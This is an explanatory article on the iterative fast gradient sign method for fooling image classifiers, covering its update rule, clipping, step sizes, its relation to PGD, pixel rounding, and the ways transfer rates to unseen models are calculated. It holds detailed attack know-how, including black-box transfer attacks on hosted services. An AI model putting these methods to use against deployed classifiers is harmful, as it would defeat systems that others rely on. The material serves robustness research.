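# The iterative fast gradient sign method and the transfer rate of adversarial images

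## Adversarial images and attackers who cannot see the model

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) alters a photograph to make an image classifier mislabel it, while changing no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as a multi-step version of an older one-step attack. The method uses the parameters of one classifier and nearly always fools that classifier. Attackers often want to fool a different classifier, whose parameters they do not have. They can still try the finished image on it, and sometimes that classifier mislabels the image too. The transfer rate is the share of images that fool the second classifier, though researchers calculate it in several ways.

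### Pixels, probabilities and loss

A digital colour photograph is an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with three numbers per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. In this literature, "pixel value" means one of these numbers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, resizes its 1,000 test photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so each has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values.

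An image classifier maps such an array to a list of probabilities, one per class, and the class with the largest probability is the label. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection in this field, has 1,000 classes, including more than one breed of sled dog. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. Training sets their values.

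Training needs a measure of error. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image and y is its true class. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. During training, the software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then shifts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. It has one number for each pixel value, positive where raising the value would raise the loss and negative where lowering it would. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients in training, can also compute this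 gradient in a single run. It needs the weights, so an outsider cannot run it on a model behind somebody else's web service.

### What the attacker may change

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still looking like a valid input to a human. Kurakin and colleagues use the word more loosely. None of their methods guarantees an error, and they call every image an attack produces adversarial, whether or not it fools a model. The looser usage is more useful here because it lets us ask what share of adversarial images succeed.

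An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network assigns the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network confuse two kinds of sled dog. The 2026 benchmark runs untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300.

An adversarial image must still resemble the original, and most of this literature measures the resemblance with the maximum norm. Under this norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. With ε = 16, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The limit applies to red, green and blue separately, and every value in the image may change by the full ε at once. Many papers divide by 255 and write the same budget as 16/255, or about 6% of the full range.

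*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* describes a perturbation budget of 16 as common practice. Kurakin and colleagues had also used 16 as their maximum, reasoning that such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". People who can compare the two versions notice the changes more than this suggests. For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and graded the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean grade stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8 and rose above 2.5 at 16. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested people on pairs of face photographs and reports 88.3% accuracy at 16, but participants could not tell the versions apart at 4.

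Without the original next to it, the change is harder to catch. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a study in which people saw clean and altered images singly, in random order, and knew to look for tampering. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at 8. The attack method matters as well as the budget. In a second test, at 16 throughout, participants picked out 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from another. (They had to choose 20 of 40 images, all of which were in fact altered, so those figures rank the methods and do not measure absolute visibility.)

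So a casual viewer may well miss a change made with a budget of 16, but an attentive one with the original at hand will usually notice it. That budget is also large by the standards of defence research. RobustBench, a benchmark for models built to resist attack, allows 4 on ImageNet, as *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) notes. The content of the change can also influence people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of one picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With budgets from 2 to 16, participants showed a slight but reliable preference for the copy that the networks also rated more cat-like.

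### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the one-step attack on which I-FGSM builds, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It follows from treating the loss as if it were linear near the image. Write η for the change to the image, with one entry ηᵢ per pixel value, and gᵢ for the matching entries of the gradient. For small changes,

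J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side as large as possible while each ηᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. The first term is fixed. Each of the others involves one pixel value only, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The size of gᵢ makes no difference to the choice: a pixel with a feeble gradient gets the same full push as one with a strong gradient, because allowance left unspent on one pixel cannot go to another. (A limit on the total length of the change, in the ordinary Euclidean sense, would lead to a step proportional to the gradient instead.) The adversarial image is therefore

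x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient for the wanted class and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that class.

That sum explains why invisible changes can have large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sign step moves the output by εmn. This shift grows with the size of the picture because n does, even though ε stays fixed. Random changes of ±ε move the output far less because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are roughly equal in size, the typical effect of such noise grows only with the square root of n. For 150,528 values that root is about 388, so the sign step moves the output about 388 times as far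 as the noise.

For logistic regression, a classifier with one linear layer, the derivation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave nearly linearly because they make training easier. The attack works on deep networks too. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a step no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

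The linear approximation becomes less accurate farther from the original image. When Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the network Inception v3, even the smallest budget they tried, 2, halved its accuracy. Raising the budget from 2 to 32 made almost no further difference. If the loss were really linear, it would have kept climbing, so the gradient at the original image is plausibly a poor guide to the loss farther away. I-FGSM takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

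### White-box, query and transfer attackers

The attacks on logistic regression, GoogLeNet and Inception v3 were all white-box attacks, in which the attacker had the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but FGSM needs only the architecture and the weights.

A black-box attacker has neither, but the term covers two kinds of attacker. A query attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which may be bare labels or full probabilities. With enough queries, this attacker can work towards an error by altering the image a little each time and keeping the changes that help. A transfer attacker has no outputs to work from, and instead runs a white-box attack on a different model whose weights are available, then submits the finished image to the target model. A transfer rate measures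 only the transfer attacker's success. Definitions in the literature do not always separate the two kinds. Wiyatno and colleagues define a black-box attack by the ability to observe outputs, which describes the query attacker. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it by lack of access to the model, which fits both.

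The model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate (also "source" or "substitute"), and the unseen model is the target (also "victim"). "Target" can also refer to a class, so an untargeted attack has a target model but no target class. Gu and colleagues describe the surrogate as a model built to approximate the target, but many experiments use a surrogate that was not built for that purpose. The 2026 benchmark, for example, makes most of its images on a ready-made network, ResNet-50, and tests them on other networks that had no part in ResNet-50's training.

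### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported both adversarial images and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). FGSM did not yet exist, and they ran a numerical optimiser on each image to find a very small change that produced an error. For the transfer experiments they used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In one experiment they split the 60,000 training digits into halves, trained two networks on the first half and a third on the second, and then altered the test digits until the first network got every one wrong. The second network, which had the same training digits as the first but different layer sizes, erred on 26.2% of these images. The third, which had the same layer sizes as the first but different training digits, erred on 5.9%. This last figure shows little transfer, since all three networks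 already erred on about 2% of clean digits and random noise of similar strength produced error rates of 2.2 to 2.6%.

Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the same changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate rose to 98% on the second network and 43% on the third, while noise of the same strength still produced an error rate below 3%. The changes therefore did transfer between networks, and the transfer rate depended heavily on their size.

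Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images occupy rare pockets, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. That would make it hard to explain why two networks share them. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial images to the networks' linear behaviour. On their account, any large enough change that points roughly along the gradient can fool a network, so adversarial images fill wide regions, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. To check this, they made adversarial images on a deep network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models erred, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of shared mistakes, and this check would not support a much stronger claim.

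The same paper also used the new attack as a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on both clean and adversarial images, with new adversarial images made against the current weights as training proceeds. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial images still transferred between the two versions of the network. Those made on the ordinary version fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while those made on the adversarially trained version fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

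Two 2016 papers turned transfer into a practical attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who sees only the labels that a remote model returns. The attacker submits a few images to the model and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. The attacker then creates new images by moving the existing ones in a direction that changes the substitute's output, submits those for labelling, and retrains, repeating the process until the substitute imitates the remote model well enough. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made on the substitute. The attack combines queries with transfer, and a substitute trained on the target's own labels is a better starting point than one trained without access to the target.

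In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the method to other kinds of model. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, they reached error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. They also measured transfer without any queries, between five kinds of model trained on MNIST. At least 49% of adversarial images transferred between neural networks trained on separate subsets of the data. Of the five kinds, the neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the images came from. The decision tree was the easiest, at 47.20% to 89.29%. Both ranges include images made on the same kind of model as the target, so they do not measure only transfer between different kinds.

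The rates for neural networks in these comparisons were measured with large perturbations, using FGSM with ε of 0.25 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 to 77 on the scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had defended perturbations of about that size for MNIST, where each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digit easily. On a photograph, the same ε would be at least four times the customary 16.

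## How the iterative fast gradient sign method works

Kurakin and colleagues called their multi-step version of FGSM the basic iterative method, and researchers still use that name alongside I-FGSM.

### The update rule

In the notation used for FGSM, the method is

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }, for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Besides the budget, the attacker chooses a step size α and a number of steps T. The first line sets the clean image as the starting point. The second line is one step, which the attacker carries out T times. The attacker runs the surrogate model on the current image xₜ and backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss there. The attacker then adds α to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtracts α from every pixel value with a negative one. Clipping moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. The image after the last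 step is the adversarial image.

With T = 1 and α = ε, the rule reduces to FGSM with clipping added. With more steps, it takes each gradient at xₜ, the image as altered so far, rather than at x. Each step needs its own backpropagation pass, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

The method does not check whether the image already fools the surrogate. If the surrogate starts to mislabel the image at the third step, the attack keeps raising the loss for the remaining steps. The final image therefore tends to lie some way past the point where the label changed.

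### Clipping

Write v for a pixel value just after a step, and x for the clean value at the same position. The clipping formula in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* is

Clip{v} = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v))

The inner part raises v to the larger of 0 and x − ε if v is below that limit. The outer part lowers v to the smaller of 255 and x + ε if v is above that limit. Each pixel value therefore has its own permitted range. Here x is always the clean value. If clipping used the value from the previous step instead, the image could drift by α at every step and end up more than ε from the original.

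*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines clipping only by the budget, which limits how far each pixel value can move from the original. Read literally, this formula would let a bright pixel's value rise above 255, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 may move between 92 and 108. A value of 5 could fall to −3, but pixel values cannot be negative, so its range is 0 to 13. A value of 250 could rise to 258, but the maximum is 255, so its range is 242 to 255.

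The method now takes ten steps with α = 1. We assume that the gradient is always positive at the first value and always negative at the second. At the third value, we assume it is positive for six steps and then negative for four. An arrow in the table marks a value that clipping has changed.

| Step | First value (92 to 108) | Second value (0 to 13) | Third value (242 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
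| Start | 100 | 5 | 250 |
| 1 | 101 | 4 | 251 |
| 2 | 102 | 3 | 252 |
| 3 | 103 | 2 | 253 |
| 4 | 104 | 1 | 254 |
| 5 | 105 | 0 | 255 |
| 6 | 106 | −1 → 0 | 256 → 255 |
| 7 | 107 | −1 → 0 | 254 |
| 8 | 108 | −1 → 0 | 253 |
| 9 | 109 → 108 | −1 → 0 | 252 |
| 10 | 109 → 108 | −1 → 0 | 251 |

At step 9 the first value reaches 109, and the formula gives min(255, 108, max(0, 92, 109)) = 108, the upper limit set by the budget. At step 6 the second value reaches −1, and the formula gives min(255, 13, max(0, −3, −1)) = 0. The second value can go no lower, although it has changed by only 5 of the 8 units the budget allows.

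The third value reaches the upper limit at step 6 and then turns back, ending 1 above where it began. Clipping after every step gives a different result here from clipping once at the end. Without clipping along the way, the same gradient signs would have taken the value up to 256 and then back to 252. Clipping at each step also means that the attacker never computes a gradient at an image with impossible pixel values.

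### Step size and number of steps

Both 2016 papers by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set α = 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit pixel value can show, and chose the number of steps by the formula

T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

The two expressions are equal at a budget of ε = 16, where both give 20 steps. At smaller budgets the second expression is smaller, giving 10 steps at a budget of 8 and 5 steps at a budget of 4. At larger budgets the first is smaller, giving 36 steps at a budget of 32. Kurakin and colleagues call the choice heuristic, meant to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At a budget of 16, a pixel value needs 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge, so four of the 20 steps are spare. A value that takes its first two steps in the wrong direction can still reach the edge, because the remaining 18 steps bring it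 to 18 − 2 = 16.

Later work mostly sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of iterations, α = ε/T. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an alternative to clipping. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* gives the usual values as ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 1.6.

Under this second setting the budget limit can never cut a step short. After t steps of size α, a pixel value has moved at most

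t · α = t · ε/T

from where it began, and this is no more than ε as long as t is no more than T. The 0 to 255 limit cannot spoil the argument. The clean value lies between 0 and 255 itself, so pushing a stray value back into that range only brings it closer to the clean one. With the usual numbers, the pixel value 100 could reach 116 only at the tenth step, after ten moves in the same direction, and would land exactly on the limit. The 0 to 255 limit still acts. A pixel value of 5 that moves down in every step goes through 3.4, 1.8 and 0.2, and then clipping stops it at 0.

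The two settings therefore use the budget differently even though ε is the same. In the ten-step version a single contrary step is enough to keep a value off the edge: nine steps up and one down leave it 12.8 above the original, and eight up and two down leave it 9.6 above. There are no spare steps to make up the difference. (This unspent budget is one of the explanations that researchers have proposed for the method's weak transfer.)

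Clipping to the budget becomes essential again when the number of steps grows but α does not shrink. The 2026 benchmark lists the same step size of 1.6 for its 300-step targeted attacks. Without clipping, 300 steps could change a pixel value by 480, which is 30 times the budget.

### What repeated gradients gain

An example with a single pixel value shows how FGSM can overshoot. Suppose that the loss depends on the change η in that value like this:

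J = 3 − 0.1(η − 3.5)²

At the clean image, η is 0, the loss is 1.775 and the slope is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 8 adds the full 8. This lowers the loss to 0.975 because the step goes in the right direction but far past the peak. I-FGSM with α = 1 reaches a loss of 2.975 after three steps. From then on, the gradient changes sign at each step, and the pixel value alternates between 3 and 4 above the original.

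A real image has many thousands of pixel values, and the slope at each one also depends on the changes to all the others. A direction that was right at the clean image can be wrong by the fifth step, and I-FGSM can correct it. Many values therefore reverse direction and finish inside their range rather than at its edge. At a budget of 32, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative methods made visibly finer changes than FGSM, and that these changes did not always reach the limit.

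In most experiments, I-FGSM fools the surrogate itself much more often than FGSM does. When Dong and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks with full access to each, FGSM fooled them on 55.3% to 72.9% of images and I-FGSM on 98.6% to 100%. In the 2026 benchmark, the white-box success rate on ResNet-50 was 49.2% with FGSM and 99.6% with I-FGSM.

The original experiments found a much smaller gain. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues ran both attacks on four networks of the Inception family with a budget of 16. The networks misclassified 62% to 70% of the FGSM images and 73% to 79% of the I-FGSM images. These rates include photographs that the networks misclassified before any attack, so the attacks caused only some of the errors. Too few steps are unlikely to be the reason for the smaller gain, since these runs took 20 steps and the 2026 benchmark took 10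 with the same budget. The two studies used different networks and code, and the cause of the gap remains unclear.

Many ImageNet experiments also report top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the true class is missing from the network's five most probable classes. In those early runs, FGSM produced a top-1 error of 65% on one Inception v3 network but a top-5 error of only 46%, so the true class often stayed in the top five even when the network's first choice was wrong. The figures for I-FGSM were 78% and 76%, so when it worked, it nearly always drove the true class out of the top five.

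Repeated gradient steps also defeat a defence that works well against a single step. Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on one-step images. At a budget of 16, the network classified 73.9% of new one-step images correctly, not far below its 77.6% on clean images. It classified only 23.2% of I-FGSM images correctly, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 25.9%.

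One reason may be that a single step leaves a recognisable pattern. When the same researchers trained a network on FGSM images, its accuracy was 87.0% on FGSM images with a budget of 16 and 76.6% on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they believe the network had learned to recover the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to predict.

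### The least-likely-class variant

Because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can end in a mere mix-up of sled dogs, Kurakin and colleagues introduced a second method to produce more striking mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. The iterative least-likely-class method first finds the class to which the surrogate gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Call it y_LL. The attack then moves towards that class:

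xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_LL)) }

The minus sign has the same role as in targeted FGSM. The starting point, clipping, step size and number of steps are the same as for I-FGSM. This is a targeted attack, but the 2016 papers score it as an untargeted one, counting any wrong label as an error.

The variant also makes it easier to isolate the effect of extra steps, because *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* includes a one-step version that targets the same class. The table gives the accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues measured for ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks under each attack.

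| Budget | One step towards the least likely class | Repeated steps towards the least likely class | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

At a budget of 2, the formula allows only two or three steps, and repetition helps a little. At a budget of 16, repetition lowers accuracy from 29.5% to 0.7%. Like FGSM, the one-step attack soon levels off, and it gains nothing from a budget above 4.

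Accuracy under I-FGSM also levels off, at about 26%, a third of the accuracy on clean images. Moving an image toward a particular wrong class evidently worked much better here than moving it away from the right one. This difference may be due more to the 2016 set-up than to the two methods, since I-FGSM achieved near-perfect results in later experiments.

### Projected gradient descent

Many papers call nearly the same attack projected gradient descent (PGD). *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) credits PGD to Madry and colleagues (2017) and notes that some researchers call its maximum-norm version I-FGSM. PGD is a general method that takes a gradient step and then projects, which means replacing the result with the nearest point in the permitted set. It counts as descent because the attacker minimizes the negative of the loss.

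Under the maximum norm, the permitted set is a box with a separate range for each pixel value. Clipping each value to its range gives the nearest point in the box, so projection and clipping are the same operation. PGD is therefore the same as I-FGSM if it starts at the clean image and steps along the sign of the gradient.

PGD usually differs from I-FGSM in its starting point. PGD with a random start first shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget, then takes gradient steps from there. This helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading, as it can be after adversarial training. Wiyatno and colleagues describe R+FGSM, which uses part of the budget for a random shift and the rest for a single FGSM step. Tramèr and colleagues, who devised it, found it stronger than two steps of I-FGSM on an adversarially trained Inception v3. A random first step should not beat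 a gradient step if the gradient is reliable, so the result suggests that training had distorted the gradient near the clean image.

A random start also makes clipping necessary even when α = ε/T. If the budget is 16 and the random shift takes a pixel value from 100 to 112, ten upward steps of 1.6 would raise it to 128, so clipping has to limit it to 116.

Readers cannot tell from the name alone which attack an experiment ran. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) treats the basic iterative method and PGD under one heading. *DMS* (2024), a study of how attacks survive storage in image files, lists I-FGSM and PGD separately and reports different success rates for them. Comparing two results requires knowing the starting point, step size and number of steps used in each.

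### Rounding to whole pixel values

If α = 1 and the photograph's pixel values and the budget are whole numbers, every image the method produces also has whole-number pixel values. A step of 1.6 would turn 100 into 101.6, which an 8-bit file cannot store. This is a problem for a transfer attacker, who has to supply the image as a file. According to *DMS*, the common formats JPEG, PNG and BMP store pixel values as integers. TIFF, RAW and OpenEXR can store fractions but are less common in this field.

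Rounding should do little damage. After ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value that has not reached the limits of 0 or 255 can differ from the original by only 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16, in either direction. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns the four fractional differences into 3, 6, 10 and 13, which shrinks two of them and increases the other two, by at most 0.4. Rounding also cannot exceed the budget, because the limits are whole numbers.

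Truncation, which drops everything after the decimal point, slightly darkens the image whether the attack raised or lowered the pixel values. For example, it turns 103.2 into 103 and 96.8 into 96.

*DMS* compares these methods with one that uses the gradient. The gradient method computes the surrogate's gradient once more at the finished image, then rounds each fractional pixel value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the attack still fails, a second stage changes the most influential values by 1. The table gives the white-box success rate of I-FGSM on ImageNet after each kind of rounding, without the second stage.

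| Network | Truncated | Nearest whole number | Rounded up | Guided by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 90.87% | 86.19% | 89.99% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.60% | 87.80% | 88.58% | 99.87% |
| VGG16-BN | 89.00% | 90.83% | 87.73% | 99.72% |

The gap between ordinary and guided rounding is 9 to 14 points, but not all of it is loss from rounding. Guided rounding is in effect one more small attack step, so it could make some images succeed that had failed before rounding.

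The settings raise a further doubt, because *DMS* states a maximum change of 0.3. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it would be about 76 on the scale from 0 to 255, and half a unit should hardly matter next to changes of that size.

Rounding matters when an image has only just crossed into a wrong class. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that it had almost no effect when the overall change was large. Attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change fared worse, because they leave the image so close to the border between two classes that rounding can move it back into the true one. Consistent with this, *DMS* found that C&W, an attack of this kind, succeeded on only 24.59% of images on Inception v3 after rounding to the nearest whole number. I-FGSM with a fixed number of steps keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so the result should be farther from the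 border.

The choice of rounding method makes little difference to transfer. *DMS* made I-FGSM images on Inception v3 and tested them on eight other networks. On average, the images fooled those networks 17.35% of the time after rounding to the nearest whole number and 18.19% of the time after the full gradient-guided procedure. With three other surrogates, the difference was between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Rounding is therefore not the main limit on I-FGSM's success against unseen models.

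Compression threatens the attack more than rounding does. Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly again after processing, among those it got right when clean and wrong after the attack. At a budget of 16, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of I-FGSM images. Blur, noise and JPEG encoding did far more damage, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. An attacker can avoid the damage from JPEG encoding by saving the image as a PNG, which compresses without loss, unless a website later converts the upload to JPEG.

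## What a transfer rate counts

If an attacker uses a surrogate model to alter 1,000 photographs and then tries them on a target model, four labels could matter for each photograph: the surrogate's and the target's, each before and after the attack. Every published transfer rate is a fraction computed from these labels. Papers differ in which photographs they leave out of the fraction, and in one well-known experiment that choice alone changes the rate from 32% to 13%.

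### Three fractions

Here x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial version and y is the true label. S(x) is the surrogate's label for x, and T(x′) is the target's label for x′. The sign # means "the number of images with".

The raw transfer rate takes in every adversarial image:

raw rate = #{T(x′) ≠ y} / #{all images}

The raw rate describes an attacker like the one Kurakin and colleagues picture, who alters every available image to cause as many errors as possible. The February 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also uses the raw rate, which it calls the "attack success rate". Its formula counts every image the target gets wrong, even if the attack failed on the surrogate or the target would have got the clean version wrong as well.

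The conditional transfer rate keeps only the images on which the attack worked against the surrogate:

conditional rate = #{S(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y, T(x′) ≠ y} / #{S(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y}

The attacker checks each finished image on the surrogate and discards those that don't fool it before sending any. The check needs no access to the target. In the version that Kurakin and colleagues use, the attacker also discards images that the surrogate misclassified when clean.

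A third fraction puts the filter on the target instead. It has no settled name, and "target-filtered rate" will do here:

target-filtered rate = #{T(x) = y, T(x′) ≠ y} / #{T(x) = y}

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) compares 60 detectors of manipulated face images using a transfer rate that includes only images the target classified correctly before the attack. This separates errors the attack caused from errors that were already there. A fake that the detector already passes as real is left out, since it needs no attack. The rate suits the target's owner, who wants to know how many correct answers an attack would spoil. A transfer attacker could not apply this filter, because it requires the target's answer on the clean image.

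### Clean error as a baseline

The three fractions would differ for an attack that returned every photograph unchanged. If the target had a clean error of 22%, the raw rate would be 22% and the target-filtered rate would be zero. The conditional rate would be undefined (0/0), because the attack would turn none of the surrogate's correct classifications into errors.

If the images that the target misclassifies when clean stay misclassified after the attack, the raw and target-filtered rates have a simple relation. With e for the target's clean error,

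raw rate = e + (1 − e) × target-filtered rate

Suppose an attack turns 40% of a target's correct answers into errors. If the target already misclassifies 22% of clean images, the raw rate is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.40, or 53%. If it misclassifies 5%, the raw rate is 43%. The less accurate target looks ten points easier to fool, even though the attack spoiled the same share of correct answers on both.

A raw transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the target's clean error. In the 2026 benchmark, for example, an adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of I-FGSM images. The main text doesn't give that network's clean error, so the attack may have caused only a small share of these errors.

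Even after subtracting clean error, a transfer rate can include errors caused by general damage to the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a budget of 16 can damage an image enough to lower accuracy on many models, even if those models share no weakness. They prefer a budget of 4 for untargeted attacks, which makes such damage less likely. Researchers can also test the target model on images with random noise of the same strength, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The error rate on these images shows how much harm comes from disturbance alone.

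### Filtering on both models, and other variants

If the attack fools the surrogate on an image it classified correctly when clean, the conditional rate can still count that image as a transfer even if the target already misclassified the clean version. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) avoids this by using only images that both models classify correctly when clean and that the surrogate misclassifies after the attack. Its transfer rate is the share of these adversarial images that the target also misclassifies.

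*TRS* (2021) sets the same conditions for a transferable image: both models must classify it correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It treats these conditions as a joint event, so the corresponding rate is a share of all images, not only of those that fooled the surrogate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that a joint rate also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack does on the surrogate. Suppose both models classify 100 photographs correctly. One attack fools the surrogate on 50 of them, and 25 of those also fool the target. Another fools the surrogate on all 100, and 40 also fool the target. The conditional rates are 50% and 40%, but the joint rates are 25% and 40%. The objection is sound if the question is how readily an adversarial image passes from one model to another, but an attacker with only these 100 photographs would still choose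 the second attack because it causes more errors in the target.

Some experiments avoid most of these differences by choosing the photographs in advance. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used 100 images that all five of its networks classified correctly, so the raw and target-filtered rates are the same. The conditional rate also matches them if the attack fools the surrogate on every image, as the paper's attack with a numerical optimiser did. Of the images which that attack made on ResNet-152, 81% fooled VGG-16. (The paper prints this as 19%, the share that VGG-16 still classified correctly.) When I-FGSM fools the surrogate on more than 99% of images, as in the 2026 benchmark, discarding the failures hardly changes the rate, and only clean error still needs to be checked.

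The 81% is not directly comparable with I-FGSM results at the usual budget of 16. In the experiment that produced it, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was about 23, and a budget of 16 would have limited that change to at most 16.

A target may also resist transferred images because it is hard to fool even with full access to it. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target. A transfer rate of 20% becomes 0.5 if the white-box attack succeeds 40% of the time, and 0.2 if it always succeeds. The quotient is useful for comparing targets of unequal strength, but it is not the share of images that fooled the target.

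Finally, an attacker may have several surrogates. Mamede and colleagues report an "oracle" rate, which counts a photograph as a success if any of its adversarial versions fools the target. In the stricter of their two settings, no surrogate shares the target's network design or was trained on all the manipulated images used to train the target. By their rules, that leaves 30 or 40 surrogates per target, and two attacks on each produce 60 or 80 versions of every photograph. The oracle rate averaged 64.48%. When they averaged over the surrogates, including those that resembled the target, the two attacks reached only 7.21% and 19.52%. The oracle rate suits an attacker who can submit every version and needs only one to succeed. It is an upper limit for an attacker with a single attempt, who would have to guess which version to send.

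### Any wrong label, the chosen label or the same label

All of these fractions count any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the condition T(x′) ≠ y changes to T(x′) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker chose. The raw targeted rate is the share of all images that the target labels y*. The conditional rate is the same share among only the images that the surrogate labels y*, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues again require both models to classify the clean image correctly. Liu and colleagues call their targeted measure the matching rate, and they picked each y* by hand to be far in meaning from the true class.

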